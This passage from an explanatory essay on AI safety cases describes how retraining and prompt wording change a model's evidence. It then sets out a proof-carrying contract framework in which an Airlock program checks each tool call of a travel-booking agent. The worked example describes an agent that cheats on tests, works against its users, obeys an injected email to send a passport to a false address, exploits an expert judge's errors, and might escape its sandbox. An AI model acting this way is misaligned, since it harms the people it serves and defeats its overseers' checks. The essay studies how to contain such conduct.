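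Retraining therefore resembles what Kelly calls an architectural change, such as a new memory-management scheme on an aircraft computer, because it alters something that every capability depends on. Its effects are harder to trace, though. Avionics engineers know what the memory-management scheme controls and can follow the recorded dependencies, but an AI developer has no record linking each behaviour to the training examples that might alter it. Nobody tracing dependencies would have predicted that training a model on insecure code would lead it to express opinions about enslaving humans.

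Suppose the company behind the chat assistant fine-tunes version 1 to write better marketing text and changes nothing else. It can still keep part of its safety case:

| Evidence | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tests that the service enforces account settings | Keep it, since the model has no part in this |
| Tests that every request goes through the safeguard | Keep it, after checking that the requests reach the new version |
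| Tests of the language check | Keep it, if the check is separate software that does not use the model |
| The 2.3% bound on harmful requests that get useful help | Measure it again, because the model's answers have changed |
| The argument that a 5% limit is acceptable | Reopen it, because a successful request may now do more damage |
| Tests of how the parts affect one another | Repeat those that involve the model |
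| The test requests and scoring rules | Reuse them to get new results, and add new kinds of request |

Putting the first three items in their own modules would save the company some work, but not much of the work on the model itself, which is probably the most expensive part.

A change can also be much smaller than retraining. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions contained a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. The weights were the same in both groups. Developers therefore have to include the instructions in the context of any claim about the model's behaviour, and treat a new sentence in them as a possible reason to reopen a contract.

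### A contract that an agent cannot break

The strongest case for separate argument about AI comes from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a framework that Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi published in October 2026. It requires an agent to prove that each action keeps an agreed contract, but requires no evidence about the agent's behaviour. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which checks the proof and makes the requested *tool call*, such as a payment or a booking, only if the proof is valid.

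In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee for the agency. It releases the fee once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

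The agency has built an agent that favours the agency's interests. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the third clause, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock returns the recorded answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a false address. It tries, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can reject both calls without detecting the agency's conflict of interest or recognising the email as an attack.

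Each tool comes with a model of what it can do. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, may lead to state *s′*, either during the call or at its end. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in state *s*. The agent may not see everything, so it has to consider every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what it can see. For each one, it must prove that

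*D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*, and *C*(*s′*) holds for every such *s′*.

The first part prevents an empty proof. If the model allowed no outcome, the second part would be true whatever the tool did, just as every component meets a contract whose assumption can never hold.

Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and is booking a hotel for at most *m* euros, including fees. The highest possible total is 900 + *m*, so the proof works only if *m* is at most 1,100. The agent can divide the budget between the nights in any way, because the contract limits only the total.

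The state may also change while the agent writes its proof, so the proof has to cover the changes that could occur during an agreed number of the Airlock's control steps. It expires after that.

The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and Lean's checker verifies them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi also formalised the framework in Lean and published the code. Their central theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. They prove it by induction, like the earlier argument about the engine controller and the thrust reverser. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every operation preserves them.

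### Combining capability modules

Writing tool models for every new contract would take a lot of work, so the framework packages them in *capability modules*. A payment module, for example, contains the payment tools, a model of each tool, the records it keeps and an account of what those records mean in the world. A contract with a different budget can reuse the module.

Each module also has a description of what may change while it is idle. Suppose engineers combine a payment module with a booking module. While the agent books a hotel, a merchant may charge an earlier payment. This is acceptable if the payment module's idle description allows such charges. More generally, the changes that can occur in the payment module during a booking (R) must all be among those its idle description allows (S). A safety case contract must meet the same condition, R ⊆ S.

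The condition can fail even if the two modules keep separate records. If the hotel's booking service could charge the family's card directly, a booking would cause a payment that the payment module does not cover. The engineers would have to revise the payment module or analyse the two together.

Engineers can also add records or tools that involve several modules, such as a register that links each order to its booking confirmation and payment. They must then show that the register stays accurate when the original tools run. This is similar to the work done in an interactions module, but the conditions are precise enough to prove.

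### What the proofs assume

The theorem about the clauses concerns the states in the tools' models. To conclude that the family's money and passport are safe in the real world, the framework needs these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A price changes faster than the model allows |
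| The Airlock's own control steps start the contract properly and preserve its clauses | The Airlock waits too long to close the contract before its deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes a payment's amount after the check |
| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel cancels a booking that the records still show as confirmed |
| The clauses express the protection the parties want | The family also wanted refundable bookings, but no clause requires them |
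| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds a network connection and sends its own emails |

Engineers can prove some of these assumptions from more specific conditions. For example, if the payment records always show at least as much as the family has spent, a limit on the recorded total also limits actual spending. Other assumptions need tests, inspections or commitments from the companies that run the services.

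The assumption about isolation matters most for modular argument. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that if it holds, engineers can establish what each tool does without involving an agent, and the result applies to every agent. The agency could retrain its agent or replace it with another company's, and the family would not need a new argument about the tools. It also would not matter if the agent behaved differently in tests, because the argument uses no tests of the agent.

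In the travel example, isolation means running the agent in a sandbox without access to the Airlock's files or passwords. AISI's results show why the parties need evidence for that particular sandbox. Retraining can also be a reason to re-examine this evidence, even though the theorem has not changed, because a more capable agent might find a way out that its predecessor missed.

### Claims that a proof can support

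The framework suits claims about actions and records that engineers can define exactly. Many important claims about AI are not of this kind:

| Claim | What a proof-carrying contract could establish |
|---|---|
| The agent spends no more than its budget | The claim itself, if the tool models and records are right |
| No answer reaches a customer before the safeguard has checked it | The claim itself, if the Airlock controls the only route to customers |
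| At most 2.3% of harmful requests get useful help | Nothing about the rate, which the company has to measure |
| An answer is harmless | Only that an agreed judge recorded it as harmless |
| The agent is not secretly working against its users | Only that it cannot break the clauses, whatever its aims |

The judge in the fourth row is what the framework calls an *expert*, a procedure that the parties choose when they sign. In the travel contract, it is an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The contract treats its verdict as true. A proof can therefore show that a hotel has a recorded rating of 7, but not that a family would find it suitable. To show that the expert's judgements are good, the parties again need behavioural evidence.

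The agent may also look for the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert wrongly gives a passing rating to 2% of unsuitable hotels, and the agency has 50 unsuitable partner hotels. Recording each verdict prevents the agent from asking again about the same hotel and evidence, but it can still submit all 50 hotels. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as for the user who sends the chat assistant 50 harmful requests. The family could ask for another clause that limits the agent to five ratings. The Airlock can enforce that limit exactly, and the chance of finding a wrongly approved hotel would fall to about 10%. Somebody still has to measure the 2% error rate on which that figure depends.
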